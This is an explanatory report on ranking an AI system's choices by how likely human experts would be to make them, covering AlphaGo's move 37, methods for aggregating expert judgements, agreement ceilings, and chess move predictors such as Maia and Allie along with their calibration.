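# Ranking an AI model's choices by how closely they match expert judgement

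## What it means to compare a model's choices with those of experts

People usually judge an AI system's decisions by how good they are, but they can also rank them by how likely human experts would have been to make the same ones. Researchers have done this for programs that play chess and Go and, with more difficulty, for systems that recommend medical treatment and for language models. There is no standard tool, so each group builds its own from records of expert decisions and some measure of agreement. The best-known single result concerns the 37th move of the second game of Go between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the Korean professional Lee Sedol, in March 2016. The estimated chance that a human would play that move was about one in ten thousand, but AlphaGo played it and won the game.

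### Move 37

DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2016) explained the simple rules of Go in *AlphaGo*, where he announced the program of that name. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid (19 lines by 19 in the full game), and each tries to capture the other's stones or surround empty space. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one.

In the second game, AlphaGo played black and placed move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to a white stone. Professionals know the shape but normally play it closer to the edge, and one match commentator double-checked his screens in case there had been a mistake. Google, DeepMind's owner, reported after the match that "based on our data" a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the move. Fan Hui, the European champion AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, said in remarks published by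 Google Arts & Culture that the figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations.

AlphaGo could play a move that it had calculated almost nobody would play, because it had separate parts for predicting people's moves, estimating who was winning, and looking ahead.

The policy network is the part that predicts human moves. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, which are set by training on examples. The policy network takes a board position and assigns a probability to every legal move. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained it on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server. The players were ranked 6 to 9 dan (dan are the grades of advanced players), and each position came with the move the human had played. Each training step adjusted the network to make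 that move slightly more probable. On positions held back for testing, the move the network rated most probable matched the human's 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from any other group.

A network trained in this way is an expert predictor, a model that learns from expert decisions to predict how likely an expert is to make each possible choice. The probability it gives a choice is that choice's human probability. In its statement, Google does not name the policy network as the source of its figure for move 37, but that is the part of AlphaGo that produces such probabilities.

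The figure is an estimate about strong online players in general, not a count of how ten thousand of them played in that position. Humans can still play moves with a figure this low. Google gave the same figure, one in ten thousand, for move 78 of the fourth game, which Lee played and which led to his only win of the match.

The second part of AlphaGo estimates value. In this report, a choice's value is an estimate of how good it is, such as the chance of winning after it, made separately from the human probability. Hassabis said DeepMind wanted "to beat the best human players, not just mimic them". Silver and colleagues first made a copy of the policy network and had it play against earlier versions of itself. They trained it by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, which made it more likely to choose moves that led to wins. The copy soon won more than 80% of its games against the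 original, which had learned only to imitate human players. The researchers then trained a value network to predict the winner from the position alone, using 30 million positions, each from a different game that the copy had played against itself.

Search, the third part, means looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing. A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can examine everything. AlphaGo sampled instead. It ran many simulated lines of play from the current position, and at each step of each line it followed the move with the highest total of two quantities:

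Q + u, where u = c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Q is the average value found so far in lines that passed through the move. P is the policy network's estimate of the probability that a human would play the move (the published version rescaled these probabilities slightly). N is the number of times the search has tried the move, T is the total number of times it has tried any move in that position, and c is a constant. The term u is therefore a bonus for moves that people are likely to play and that the search has not yet explored much. As the search tries a move more often, the bonus shrinks and the choice depends mainly on Q. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

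With the published setting, c = 5, a move with P = 0.0001 that the search has never tried has a bonus of 0.05 after 10,000 simulated lines. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so this bonus is worth about two and a half percentage points of winning chance. A move with P = 0.4 has the same bonus if the search has already tried it 4,000 times. The search does eventually try the unlikely move, but a single try halves its bonus, and from then on the search will return to it only if the lines that follow it look good. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, infers that the move must have had a very high value to overcome so low a probability, but its value only had to be sufficiently higher than those of its rivals. These settings also belong to the version that played Fan Hui in October 2015, and the version that played Lee may have differed.

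Human habits shaped even AlphaGo's search, because a network trained to imitate human moves determined where it looked first. When Silver and colleagues replaced that network with the stronger, self-taught one, AlphaGo played worse. They guessed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the self-taught network had narrowed to the one it rated best.

### Three questions that look like one

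Comparing a model's choice with those of experts can mean asking whether experts would make the same choice, whether the model reached it as an expert would, or whether experts could come to understand it. People discussing AlphaGo's move 37 tend to shift from one of these questions to another.

Lee's own reaction is an example. In a remark on Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, he says he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but the move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." He drew a conclusion about what kind of thing AlphaGo was from an unexpected choice. Yet AlphaGo found move 37 with the same networks and search that produced its most ordinary moves. "Creative" may still be the right word, but the surprise alone does not establish it.

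People close to the project have described AlphaGo's play in opposite terms. Fan Hui says that the tradition, theory and teaching of human play do not influence its decisions. Silver and colleagues compare it with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and examined thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo, and they call AlphaGo's more selective approach "perhaps closer to how humans play". The published design partly conflicts with Fan Hui's description, since a network trained on human games steered the search, though later versions learned without human games. The one-in-ten-thousand figure is consistent with both descriptions because it concerns only the move and how likely people were to play it.

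Whether experts can understand a choice is a separate question, because they may come to agree with a move they would never have made. Silver and colleagues recorded a small example from an informal game between Fan Hui and AlphaGo. Fan Hui answered one of AlphaGo's moves with a different reply from the one it had predicted, but in his commentary after the game he preferred the predicted reply. He also says that move 37 has let players think differently about Go, but finding out whether experts can learn a machine's strategy takes experiments designed for that purpose.

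Suppose a navigation app sends a driver down the main road on an ordinary morning. Nearly every local taxi driver would go the same way, so nobody needs an explanation, even though the methods are very different: the app compares travel times over many routes, while the taxi drivers go that way out of habit. The next day the app, using the same method, sends the driver through a housing estate. Hardly any taxi driver would do that, but all of them would understand the choice on hearing that a lorry had blocked the bridge. If the estate turned out to be slightly quicker every Tuesday, for reasons nobody could find, sending drivers that way would be a good choice that experts neither expect nor understand.

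### What goes in and what comes out

To make the comparison, a researcher needs a set of cases, the possible choices in each case, an expert reference and a measure of agreement. The expert reference combines the judgements of many experts. The model under test is the system whose choices the researcher is ranking.

Most of this is already available for Go. Each case is a board position, the rules fix the full list of possible moves, and online servers hold records of millions of decisions by strong players. But once a game is well under way, its exact position has probably never come up before, so the records don't include anyone else's decision in it. A number for move 37 therefore had to come from a model that predicts expert choices. AlphaGo was unusual in having such a predictor as one of its own parts. Ranking another program's moves would usually require a separate predictor.

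We can rank a model's choices by the probability that an expert would have made them. Suppose that a program makes four moves in four positions, and the expert predictor gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.02 and 0.0001. The moves rank in that order, with the one that experts would most probably have made at the top and something like move 37 at the bottom. The crudest measure of agreement, whether the model picked the experts' favourite, would not distinguish move 37 from a move that a third of strong players would make, since neither is the favourite.

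Such a list ranks choices by how expected they are, not by how good they are. If 250 legal moves share a total probability of one, the average move gets 0.4%, and a predictor that puts most of the probability on a few moves leaves very little for the rest. Most of those low-probability moves are presumably bad. Hassabis makes a similar point in the Google Arts & Culture exhibition, that anyone can play an original move by playing at random, but a move is creative only if it is also effective.

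Showing that a choice is good requires a separate estimate of its value. Hassabis calls move 37 the critical move that helped AlphaGo win. He may be right, but AlphaGo also won three other games in the match, and a later win is weak evidence that a particular move was good. A better test would compare the chance of winning after move 37 with the chance after the moves a professional would have considered.

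The ranking directly measures only whether experts would make the same choice as the model. Other tests are needed to find out how the model reached that choice and whether experts could come to understand it.

### Why people want such a ranking

Demand for such a ranking is strongest where people must oversee a system that is better at its task than they are. A supervisor who is the better player can check a move by working out what should have been played, but the professionals watching move 37 could not do that. Supervisors can at least use a ranking to find the choices that might most deserve their attention, which are those at the bottom, where their own experience helps least. The ranking seems useful for deciding which cases to review, but risky as a reason to approve the rest. A choice that experts would make can still be wrong, since experts share mistakes, and a system can arrive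 at a familiar choice for a bad reason.

Teachers and players are interested in the bottom of the list because a choice with a low human probability and a high value may be something that experts have overlooked. Google's statement after the match described AlphaGo as finding solutions that people "either have been trained not to play or would not consider". Lee (2024), in *8 years later*, writes that Go players around the world have since used AlphaGo to look for new moves and strategies. People at DeepMind have high hopes for the same effect outside games. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, treats move 37 as a signal that the techniques were ready for scientific problems. One move in a board game is weak evidence for that, and he is describing his own company's work.

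Many faults will also turn up in the same part of the list. The commentator was sensible to check his screens for a mistake, because a slip in relaying the move, a defect in the program and a real discovery would all have appeared at that moment as a stone where no professional expected one. In Go, a value estimate helps to tell them apart within minutes, and the result of the game gives some further check. A doctor faced with an unexpected treatment recommendation may wait years to learn whether it was good, and for a single patient may never find out.

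## Collecting and combining expert judgements

Researchers build an expert reference from three kinds of data: records of decisions experts made at work, a panel's ratings of a set of options, and comparisons in which an expert picks the better of two options. Each kind of data is incomplete, and every method of combining the judgements adds its own assumptions.

### Records, ratings and comparisons

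Recorded decisions come from people who had something at stake. The Go players whose moves trained AlphaGo's policy network were trying to win. There can also be very many records, because nobody has to ask the experts anything. But a record usually contains only one expert's choice, not the options the expert nearly took. It may also lack something the expert knew. A hospital database might include a patient's blood results but not her remark that she would never remember to take a pill twice a day. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context, meaning information that affects a person's judgement but is missing from the model's training data. Records may also include decisions that people didn't make, as in chess, where some of the recorded players are computers.

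Panel ratings let researchers ask about every option, including those that nobody would choose, and put the same case to several experts. But experts use rating scales differently, so one person's 4 out of 5 may be another's 2. Ratings can also depend on the rater's starting point, an effect known as anchoring. Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, suspected that anchoring had lowered agreement in earlier studies that asked chemists to score molecules one at a time.

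Experts can also judge options through paired comparisons, in which they pick the better of two. Most people find this easier than scoring each option or putting a long list in order, and it needs no scale. However, a comparison doesn't show how good either option is, because one wins even when both are terrible. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly with the number of options. A Go position with 250 legal moves has 31,125 pairs, so experts can compare only a small fraction of them.

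### From counts to strengths

The simplest way to combine judgements is to count them. If 22 of 40 doctors choose the same drug for a patient, the drug's human probability is 0.55. Counting doesn't require a theory of how experts decide, but many experts must judge the same case.

Paired comparisons need another step, because researchers have to turn scattered results into a single order. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a positive number, its strength π. The probability that an expert prefers A to B is then

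P(A over B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

An equivalent form uses λ, the natural logarithm of the strength:

ln [P / (1 − P)] = λ_A − λ_B

The left-hand side is the log-odds of preferring A. If 30 of 40 experts prefer A to B, the odds are 30 to 10, or 3, and the log-odds are ln 3, about 1.10. With only 40 experts, that estimate is rough. The usual 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.8, which corresponds to 59% to 86% of experts preferring A.

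*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The Elo ratings of chess players are closely related to the model.

The model's main advantage is that it can estimate the results of comparisons nobody made. Suppose experts also prefer B to C by 2 to 1. Bradley–Terry multiplies the odds, so it predicts that experts would prefer A to C by 6 to 1, or in 86% of comparisons. The strengths of A, B and C are then in the ratio 6 to 2 to 1. For a choice among all three, dividing each strength by the total gives human probabilities of 67%, 22% and 11%. This last step relies on an assumption the psychologist Duncan Luce set out in 1959, that the relative odds of two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. The assumption fails when two options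 are nearly identical, such as two brands of one drug, because they take choices mainly from each other.

Researchers also need enough comparisons, arranged so that the strengths can be estimated. Hamilton and colleagues explain that the strengths are finite only if, however the options are split into two groups, some option in each group has beaten one in the other. An option that wins every comparison therefore has no finite strength. Even when the estimates exist, they can be unstable if few comparisons link the options. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) adds that the standard method does not fully account for the uncertainty in the resulting ranks.

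More data will not help if experts' preferences do not have the form that the Bradley–Terry formula requires. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines this problem. Disagreement among experts is a common cause. Suppose 55 of 100 doctors rank three treatments in the order A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, and B beats C by 100 to 0. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when researchers pool judgements from people who disagree and compare every pair equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks options by their average rate of winning, which voting theorists call the Borda count. A's average is 55% and B's is 72.5%, so B comes top, although most of the doctors rank A first.

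Borda's order is wrong as a ranking of how likely humans are to choose each treatment, though it may be a sensible guide to which treatment is most widely acceptable. A researcher who has first choices should count them, and use Bradley–Terry only where counting is impossible.

### Weighting the raters

Counting votes treats every expert equally, even though some are more careful or better informed than others. Researchers could weight each expert's votes by accuracy if they knew the right answers, but they usually collect expert judgements because they do not know them.

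*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for estimating raters' error rates when the true answers are unknown. It was developed for patient records, where several doctors may take a history from the same patient and write down different things. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate how often each rater gives each answer when a particular answer is true. It then uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

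*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, by Passonneau and Carpenter, gives an example of how the weighting can overturn a majority. In the example, 20% of items belong to category 1 and the rest belong to category 2. Raters X and Y put an item in category 1, and rater Z puts it in category 2. The method has already estimated the following error rates.

| Rater | Answers "1" when the truth is 1 | Answers "1" when the truth is 2 |
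|---|---|---|
| X | 75% | 40% |
| Y | 65% | 30% |
| Z | 90% | 20% |

For each category, one multiplies its frequency by the probability of each answer that the raters gave:

Category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

Category 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

Dividing each value by their sum gives category 1 a probability of 0.11 and category 2 a probability of 0.89, so category 2 wins despite the two-to-one majority for category 1. Its probability is this high partly because it is more common. If the categories were equally common, category 2 would still win, but with a probability of only 0.66.

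Dawid–Skene can be a worthwhile improvement on majority voting. In a simulation described in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), with three, five or seven votes per item, it recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often. The simulated raters erred independently at fixed rates, which is close to what the method assumes, but real experts trained in the same place may share mistakes.

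Because the method has no outside source of truth, it judges raters largely by whether they agree with their peers. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls this "a popularity contest for labels". An expert who is right where everyone else is wrong will look unreliable.

A more basic difficulty with using Dawid–Skene for an expert reference is that it treats disagreement as error around one true answer. That is reasonable when the question is whether a scan shows a fracture, but much less so when the question is how likely experts are to choose surgery, since the doctors who would not operate are part of the answer. Giving those doctors less weight would overstate how much the profession agrees.

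### What 35 chemists preferred

Medicinal chemists help decide which molecules a drug project should make and test next, and they rely partly on an intuition they find hard to put into rules. Choung and colleagues tried to learn that intuition from 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis. They showed each chemist two molecules and asked which one they would follow up in the early stages of a search for a drug. They kept the question vague so that the chemists would answer quickly, from instinct.

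Before the main study, the researchers checked whether chemists shared any intuition that a model could learn. Nine chemists in one trial round and 14 in another judged the same 200 pairs of molecules, and saw 20 pairs a second time. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between chemists was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. With two options, each chosen about half the time, this means two chemists picked the same molecule in roughly 70% and 66% of pairs. Chemists agreed with their own earlier answers more often, with an average kappa of about 0.6, but individual scores ranged from 0.16 to 1.

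After the first round, some chemists complained about "plague vs. cholera" pairs, in which both molecules had obvious problems. The researchers removed such molecules, but agreement was slightly lower in the second round, possibly because the filter had also removed some easy decisions, in which only one molecule was obviously bad.

In the main study, the chemists gave more than 5,000 answers over several months. The researchers trained a neural network to score molecules from their structure, and used the difference between two scores to predict which molecule a chemist would prefer. This is Bradley–Terry, except that the network calculates each strength from the molecule's features, so it can also score molecules that no chemist has seen. After every 1,000 answers, the researchers chose new pairs on which the network's predictions were most uncertain. On a measure where guessing gets 0.5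 and perfect prediction gets 1, the network's result on pairs it had not trained on rose from about 0.6 after 1,000 answers to more than 0.74 after 5,000, and was still rising at the end of the data.

The learned score did not closely track any of the standard chemical properties that Choung and colleagues calculated. No correlation was above 0.4, and the highest was with QED, an existing formula for how much a molecule resembles known drugs. The score slightly favoured molecules that are easier to make and those with more varied features, but they considered these tendencies too weak to support strong claims.

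The score separated approved drugs from molecules that a computer had assembled by combining atoms in every permitted way, and at first it seemed much better at this than QED. Much of that advantage came from the drugs being larger than the computer's molecules. When the researchers limited the comparison to smaller drugs, QED also did well in some size ranges, and for the very smallest approved drugs both scores performed about as well as guessing.

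They also had a program design molecules to get the best possible score. When the program pushed the score close to the limits of what the network had seen in training, some designs became odd or chemically invalid. The score was a fair guide to chemists' taste only among molecules like those the chemists had judged. The researchers also didn't test whether the preferred molecules succeeded in a real project, so the score estimates what chemists like and is little evidence of a molecule's value.

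Since agreement in the trial rounds had been reasonable, the researchers in the main study gave each new pair to only one chemist and treated all 35 as a single judge. This let them cover many more molecules, but a single answer doesn't show whether the other 34 chemists would have agreed or been evenly divided. Some chemists do have opposite tastes. In *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, Kutchukian and colleagues (2012) found two whose preferences for ring structures clearly contrasted. Pooling such chemists' answers gives a score somewhere between their preferences.

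### The agreement ceiling

The agreement ceiling is the highest agreement with experts that any model could reach, given that experts disagree with one another. Suppose experts split 55, 30, 14 and 1% over four options. A model that picks the most popular option agrees with 55% of the experts, and any other choice agrees with fewer, so the ceiling is 55%. Over many cases, the ceiling is the average of each case's largest share.

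Two experts drawn at random from this group make the same choice with probability 0.55² + 0.30² + 0.14² + 0.01², or about 41%. A model that always picks the experts' favourite reaches the ceiling of 55%, so it agrees with experts more often than they agree with each other, even if it is no more skilled than they are.

Averaging several people's ratings removes some of their individual quirks, so a model can agree with the average more closely than two people agree with each other. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, two experts had a kappa of only 0.40 on the quality they found hardest to judge. Two language models that rated the same replies had kappas between 0.63 and 0.72 with the experts' average, across all the qualities. The study warns against concluding that the models outperformed the experts. *Evaluation of taxonomic and neural embedding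 methods for calculating semantic similarity* (2022) cites a program whose ratings of how alike two words are had a correlation of 0.76 with people's average ratings. The supposed human limit, based on agreement between pairs of people, was 0.67.

Comparing individuals with the group gives a better upper limit for ratings. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) repeatedly sampled answers from single participants, measured their agreement with the combined answers, and averaged the results. It notes that a model may still exceed this estimate.

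The chemists' trial rounds allow a rough estimate of the ceiling. If two chemists agree on 70% of pairs, the ceiling is between 70% and about 82%. It is 70% if chemists are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 82% if they split about 82 to 18 on every pair. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* reused 1,000 of the main study's pairs to test whether language models share chemists' preferences. By this estimate, a language model that matched 75% of the answers would be close to the best possible result, though a reader expecting 100% would think it mediocre.

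Small panels make the ceiling look too high. If experts are evenly divided between two options and a researcher asks only two of them, those two will agree half the time, so the largest share choosing the same option will average 75% instead of the true 50%. With one expert per case, as in most game records, the largest share is always 100%.

Many test sets for AI systems record only one answer to each question as correct. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 questions from each of ten tests of everyday reasoning and had 240 people answer them on sliders from 1 to 100. On average, 63.5% of people agreed with the official answer. For more than a quarter of the 300 questions, fewer than half did.

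Agreement varied widely between tests. It was 90% for simple ethical questions but 32% for judging whether a remark was supportive, where random guessing among three answers would give 33%. Responses to some questions formed two separate peaks because people had understood the question differently. Of all slider ratings, 58% fell between 20 and 80, so people often had doubts that a yes-or-no answer would hide.

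The participants were members of the public, and the tests needed no special knowledge, so these figures do not measure how far experts disagree. The researchers also had to count slider responses of 50 or above as a yes, which will have created some disagreement. Still, the results are a good reason to keep every response. A model that gave the official answer to all 300 questions would score 100% but often disagree with most people. Ying and colleagues add that a split group may consist of people who are each quite certain. Their example is the photograph of a dress that some people see as one colour and some as another, with hardly anyone in doubt. Researchers can find this out only by asking each person how sure they are.

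### Choosing the experts

Whoever builds the reference must decide who counts as an expert, and a stricter standard usually means less data. Choung and colleagues included laboratory, computational and analytical chemists at different levels of seniority. That range works well for learning what chemists at Novartis would generally prefer, but less well for learning what the firm's most successful drug designers would prefer. The standard should depend on how the reference will be used. For example, a hospital that wants to know which recommendations would surprise its heart specialists should not ask general practitioners, however many are available.

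Experts with equally good credentials may belong to different schools of thought. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 language model replies to messages about mental health. The psychiatrists trained together on the scales for 90 minutes and then rated each reply on eight qualities. Differences between the replies accounted for only about 27% of the variation in the ratings. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from measurement error. The psychiatrists disagreed more on replies about suicide and self-harm than on replies about attention disorders.

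Interviews suggested that much of this disagreement was principled. One psychiatrist asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. The third cared most about whether the reply suited the person's culture, and also wanted the model to state that it was an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, so the third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 a 2 out of 5 for respecting boundaries. The first gave many of the same replies a 4. Averaging those two scores gives a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's standard.

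Because the study used one psychiatrist for each outlook, it cannot separate a school of opinion from one person's habits. But the case for keeping schools apart does not depend on this study. Suppose there are two equally large schools of surgeons, and for a given kind of case one chooses operation A 90% of the time while the other chooses operation B 90% of the time. The pooled reference gives each operation 50%, so the agreement ceiling is 50%, compared with 90% within either school. A model that always chose A would score no better than chance against the pool, although it would agree with one school in 90% of cases.

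It seems most practical to record who made each judgement, so that researchers can calculate both pooled figures and figures for each school. They should average only when the differences look like noise. If the raters' identities have been lost, a method proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues can help. It estimates a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score, and a wide range can be a sign that the data mix people with different aims.

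Separate schools each need enough members, and the number depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. For average ratings, a standard formula gives the reliability of a panel of k experts from the reliability r of one:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Reliability means the share of variation that reflects real differences between the things experts rate. With the psychiatrists' r of 0.27, averaging three raters gives a reliability of about 0.53, which matches the figure Jafari and colleagues report. Averaging nine would give about 0.77, above the usual threshold for "excellent". Larger panels help little when experts barely agree. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), eight to ten experts rated each transcript of a simulated counselling session. On most scales, a single expert's reliability was between 0.20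 and 0.26, and the estimated reliability of the averaged ratings was around 0.8. On one scale, a single expert's reliability was 0.03, and averaging raised it only to 0.30. Even a reliable average can be a compromise that no expert would defend.

Estimating rare choices takes far more people. If 1% of experts would choose an option, two out of three panels of 40 will include nobody who would choose it. For a choice that a human would make with a probability of one in ten thousand, like AlphaGo's move 37, a researcher would need about 30,000 experts facing the same position to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

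## Predicting what experts would choose in a new case

Nobody can show one position to 30,000 experts, and most new positions have no recorded choices, so researchers rely on an expert predictor that has learned from people's decisions in other positions. The best-documented expert predictors are for chess, because the website Lichess publishes its players' games with both players' ratings.

### How researchers train a predictor

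*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Maia-3, a network that predicts human chess moves. The researchers used Lichess blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025, in which each player has a few minutes for the whole game. Weaker players are over-represented on Lichess, so they sampled the games to give 22 rating bands roughly equal weight. They left out moves by players who were nearly out of time.

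The input records what stands on each of the board's 64 squares using 12 numbers, one for each kind of white and black piece. The researchers add the seven previous positions in the same form, because earlier moves can reveal a player's plan.

They also attach both players' ratings to every square. The network learns one list of 128 numbers for a rating of 0 and another for a rating of 5000, and represents every real rating as a blend of the two. A rating of 2000, for example, is 60% of the first list plus 40% of the second. This lets a single network make different predictions for a beginner and a grandmaster in the same position.

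The output is a score for every pair of starting and destination squares, with extra scores for pawns that promote. A standard formula turns the scores of the legal moves into probabilities that add up to one:

P(move) = e^(score of move) / sum of e^(score) over all legal moves

As with AlphaGo's policy network, the target is the move the person played, whether or not it was good. Training reduces the surprisal of that move, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to a person playing it. Surprisal is 0.69 for a move with a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for one with a probability of 0.01. Training ran for a million steps, each using a batch of positions.

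Surprisal is a good training target because a network gets the lowest average surprisal by predicting the true probabilities. Suppose 70% of players would choose move A and 30% move B. A network that gives A a probability of 0.7 has an average surprisal of 0.61. The average rises to 0.76 if it gives A 0.9, and to 0.69 if it gives A 0.5. Each position in the records has only one player's choice, so the records never show the 70–30 split, but training on thousands of similar positions moves the network towards it.

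Maia-3 makes its prediction without search. The first predictor in this line did better without it, even though looking ahead is a large part of chess.

### From Maia to Maia-3

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) first tested whether existing chess engines, which are programs built to win, could predict human moves. Stockfish, the leading engine, matched people's moves 33 to 41% of the time. Online chess sites weaken engines for human opponents by limiting how far they search, but this did not make Stockfish's moves more like people's. Its strongest versions were generally the best at predicting even weak players' moves. Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, matched people's moves at most 46% of the time.

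The researchers then trained nine networks, called Maia, on 12 million human games each. Each network learned from games in one 100-point rating band between 1100 and 1900, and was most accurate on players at or near that level. The highest accuracy was just under 53%. Adding a small amount of search lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, presumably because search finds strong moves that players at these levels often miss.

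Nine separate networks, each predicting the moves of players at one rating level, can contradict one another. One may predict that players rated 1500 will find the right move, the next that players rated 1600 will blunder, and the next that players rated 1700 will find it again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with one network that takes both players' ratings as input. Its probability for the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of a sample of positions, compared with 1% for the original networks. Without this consistency, a ranking of a model's choices against a particular level of player may change for no good reason when that level moves by 100 points.

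Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built the chess program Allie the way others build language models, with chess moves in place of words. Allie also predicts how long a person would think about a move, and one version searches further ahead when the predicted time is longer.

For testing, Zhang and colleagues collected 884,049 positions from blitz games played on Lichess in 2022. They dropped the opening moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left. Monroe and colleagues used the same positions, so we can compare all four predictors on top-choice agreement, which is how often the predictor's most probable move is the one the person played. In chess this is called move-matching accuracy.

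| Predictor | Player's rating | Earlier moves | Search | Top-choice agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (2020) | Network for the nearest band | Last six by each player | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 (2024) | Input, in bands | No | No | 52.0% |
| Allie (2025) | Input, on a continuous scale | Whole game | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 (2026) | Input, on a continuous scale | Last seven positions | No | 57.1% |

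Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.1 points. Search contributed little to Allie's result, since the version without it scored 55.7%. GPT-3.5, an older general-purpose language model from OpenAI, scored 53.7%, beating both Maia and Maia-2, although it is not known to have had chess-specific training. It had the advantage of receiving all the earlier moves, while Maia received only the last six by each player and Maia-2 received none.

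Earlier moves matter. When Monroe and colleagues trained a small version of Maia-3 on the current position alone, it scored 54.0%. With the seven previous positions it scored 55.4%, and extending the history to 31 positions brought no further gain. Some of Maia-3's lead over Maia-2 therefore comes from giving the network more information. The design of the network also helped, since Maia-3 has fewer than a quarter as many adjustable values as Allie. (A later section discusses the chess concepts researchers have found inside it.)

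### Why 57% may be a good result

A chess position has at least 20 legal moves on average, so random guessing would match people's moves only about 5% of the time. The upper limit, the agreement ceiling, is well below 100%, but nobody knows its exact value because the records show only one player's choice for nearly every position.

Monroe and colleagues think predictors are already close to the highest accuracy possible for weak and average players. Accuracy for these players seems to plateau at around 50%, and larger networks improve it only slightly. They attribute this to such players being simple to model but inconsistent. Strong players are more consistent, but their reasons for a move are harder to learn, and larger networks improved accuracy several times more for them. If they are right, most of the remaining error for average players is disagreement that no predictor could remove.

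A plateau is only indirect evidence of a ceiling, because all the networks might lack the same information. In the test with earlier positions, for example, some choices that looked random from the board alone became predictable once the network also had the preceding moves.

The average also combines very easy positions with very hard ones. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that every predictor did better when one move was much stronger than the rest, as when a player has to recapture a piece. Allie matched 87% of pawn promotions. Its agreement on contested decisions must be lower than its average, and those are probably the decisions for which someone would want a ranking. Percentages from different sets of positions are hard to compare because the mix of easy and hard positions can differ.

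### Checking the probabilities

Top-choice agreement tests only which move the predictor ranks first. Two predictors that always rank the same move first get the same score, even if one gives that move a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.4. But ranking moves by how likely a human is to play them depends on the probabilities themselves, including the very small ones, so the predictor must also be calibrated. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, people play about 10% of the moves to which it gives a 10% probability.

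To check this, a researcher takes games that were not used in training and lists every legal move in every position with its predicted probability. The researcher then groups moves with similar probabilities and counts how many of them people played. If 50,000 moves have predictions close to 0.10, people should have played about 5,000 of them. If they played only 3,500, the predictor overestimates the probability of such moves. Repeating the count for each rating band and each stage of the game can reveal errors that cancel out overall, such as predictions that are too high for beginners and too low for masters.

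Checking very small predicted probabilities takes a great deal of data. If a million moves are each given a one in ten thousand chance of being played, and the predictions are accurate, people should have played about 100 of them, though chance alone would often change that count by 10 or more. Chess has enough games for this check, and the 884,049 test positions contain at least 17 million legal moves. Few other fields have nearly as much data, so a very small predicted probability that a doctor would choose a particular treatment, for instance, will usually be an extrapolation that nobody can check.

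A predictor can be calibrated but useless, for example if it ignores the position and gives every move its overall frequency. Average surprisal on new games is a better single measure because it penalises both wrong probabilities and vague ones.

Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, use a different measure, expected accuracy, which is the average probability that a predictor gives to the move the person played. When they tested Allie without search on blitz games, its expected accuracy was 44% and its top-choice agreement was 56%. They interpret higher expected accuracy in one of their own models as a sign of better calibration, but the measure rewards overconfidence. In the earlier example, where 70% of players choose A and 30% choose B, a predictor with the correct probabilities has an expected accuracy of 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. One that is certain everybody will choose A has an expected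 accuracy of 70%, even though its surprisal would be infinite the first time somebody chose B.

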